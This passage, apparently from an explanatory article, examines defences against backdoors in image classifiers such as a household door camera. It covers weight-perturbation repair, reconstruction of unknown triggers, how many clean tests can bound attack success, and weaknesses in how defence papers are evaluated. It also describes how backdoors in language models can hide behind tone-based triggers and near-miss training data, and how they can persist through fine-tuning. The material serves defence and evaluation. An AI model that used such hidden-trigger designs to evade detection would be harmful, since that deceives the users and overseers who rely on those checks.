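FT-SAM disturbs the weights in whatever direction most increases the error on clean images. This method instead always disturbs them towards the infected model, where the backdoor is stronger and there is more to correct. The training images include both clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the method lowered average attack success from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retraining brought it back only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where attack success rose to 7.5% on average and 14.3% for one trigger. (The paper's text puts the average below 4.5% on all three datasets, which its own table contradicts.)

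A user already has the infected weights the method needs, but choosing ρ, the size of the disturbance, is harder. Min and colleagues recommend the largest value that keeps clean accuracy above a chosen limit, such as 92%. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, however, they used 0.5 for two triggers and 0.9 for the other two, and a user doesn't know which kind of trigger the model has.

The situation Min and colleagues tested doesn't apply to a household that always adapts the model to its own photographs. The danger comes later, if the household adds a new resident using pictures from a doubtful source or sends the cleaned model back into a federation with an attacker. Clean data isn't a complete safeguard, since the patch backdoor that Iwahana and colleagues had partly pruned away returned in full after clean fine-tuning. The safest course is to repeat all available checks after every adaptation.

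### Searching for an unknown trigger

A user who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it, as Shapley pruning does, by looking for a class that the model predicts after an unusually small change to the images. The user can then add the reconstructed pattern to images that the search didn't use. If the model predicts the same class for those too, the user has good reason to distrust the model.

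In the two-feature classifier, an image of something else lies at (−1, 0). The shortest change that moves it to the target's boundary is its distance from zero score divided by the length of the weights:

| Classifier | Weights | Shortest change |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | (2, 6) | 0.32 |
| After partial reset and clean training | (2, 1.8) | 0.74 |
| Never infected | (2, 0) | 1.00 |

A user who flags anything below half the normal length would catch the infected classifier but pass the repaired one, even though a slightly stronger trigger still works on the repaired one.

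Finding a pattern proves little by itself, because models without backdoors have such patterns too. In Iwahana and colleagues' method, a shift towards each class must exist if there are more features than competing classes and the differences between the classes' weights are independent. A model with five residents as its classes and 64 features would normally meet this condition. Only an unusually short shift is evidence of a backdoor, and with five classes there are few other shifts to compare it with. The method's own threshold can't flag any class when there are only five, so the user would need a different outlier test, which would be less reliable than with more classes.

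Failing to find a pattern proves even less. The search assumes a particular kind of trigger, such as a small patch or a single shift that works for every image. It may miss a slight warp of the whole image, or a hat that works only when one particular man wears it. Language models can have triggers with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, but not to the topic itself. The model's training data also contains near misses, which teach it to behave normally when a prompt comes close to the trigger. A user could therefore try very similar prompts and see nothing wrong.

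Even a successful reconstruction may recover only part of the trigger. Min and colleagues found that models repaired with reconstructed triggers relearned the backdoor, while those repaired with the real one didn't, evidently because the reconstruction had missed some of the features involved. An attacker can also design a backdoor to withstand the search for its trigger, as with the persistent backdoor, which still succeeded 88% of the time after I-BAU.

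### What 25 successful tests can prove

Suppose the user does learn the trigger and runs 25 independent tests, none of which produces the attacker's answer. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)²⁵. The largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

An attack that works 11% of the time could therefore pass the test. The user needs 59 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

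The household can't easily run even 25 such tests. Photographs of strangers in the hat won't work, because even a camera with no backdoor identifies a stranger as the target about one time in five. The four residents other than the target would have to wear the hat. Five new photographs of each would make 20 tests, which gives a limit of 14%.

Those 20 tests aren't independent either. If the backdoor depends mostly on who is wearing the hat, five pictures of the same person amount to about one test, and the 20 amount to about four. Four independent tests without a failure would allow a true failure rate of up to 53%.

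The calculation also covers only the trigger tested. Twenty-five harmless results with a black cowboy hat don't show whether a pair of glasses would trigger a backdoor, and the attacker didn't choose the trigger at random from a list that the user could sample. Trying on a few hats and glasses is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and finding even one that consistently causes failures would be informative.

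### How evaluations overstate success

Users can measure so little themselves that they depend on published tests. The November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues examined how 183 papers on backdoor defences ran their tests. It found heavy use of easy image datasets, along with several habits that make defences look better than they are.

For about 58% of the proposed defences, researchers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. That is more than the review's introduction suggests when it says such tests are "almost never" done, but roughly two fifths of the defences still have no evidence against a prepared attacker. In the flat-region results, FT-SAM's figure for the same patch went from 2.5% to 100%, which shows how much a prepared attacker can matter. Most papers also relied on old attacks, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers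 measured how well the attack was hidden.

Reporting was also incomplete. Papers reported attack success for about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. Some of these papers are about detecting poisoned data, where other measures make more sense. But when a paper about repairing models leaves out clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether the method simply broke the model. Most papers also didn't discuss what the defence does to a model with no backdoor, which is what many cautious users will have.

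A typical paper used three datasets and one to three types of network. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on one convolutional network but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. Easy tests are still needed alongside difficult ones, since another defence left the old BadNets patch working 93.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues avoided some of these problems, but their attack success rate for faces still rests on photographs of one man. A sound evaluation of cleaning for few-shot learners would report:

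- clean accuracy on the user's new classes, next to that of a blank network trained on the same few examples
- attack success on new triggered images, leaving out those of the target class, and the rate for the same images on a model that never had the backdoor
- the number of people or objects in those images, and the uncertainty that follows from it
- results for several triggers, target classes and separately infected models, with the worst case as well as the average
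- how the experimenters chose settings such as δ and ρ, which they should do without using the trigger
- results against an attacker who knows the repair and has prepared the model for it
- attack success after the user adapts the cleaned model again, first with clean examples and then with a few poisoned ones
- the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning, with and without the trigger
- what the same repair does to an uninfected model, and how long it takes on ordinary hardware

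*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) has a useful design for testing repeated adaptation. The experimenters plant a backdoor in a language model, fine-tune it on clean examples of the poisoned task, and then train it on programming and mathematics. In a few-shot version, a tester could clean the door camera's model with one household's photographs, adapt it to a second household, and then test the hat again.
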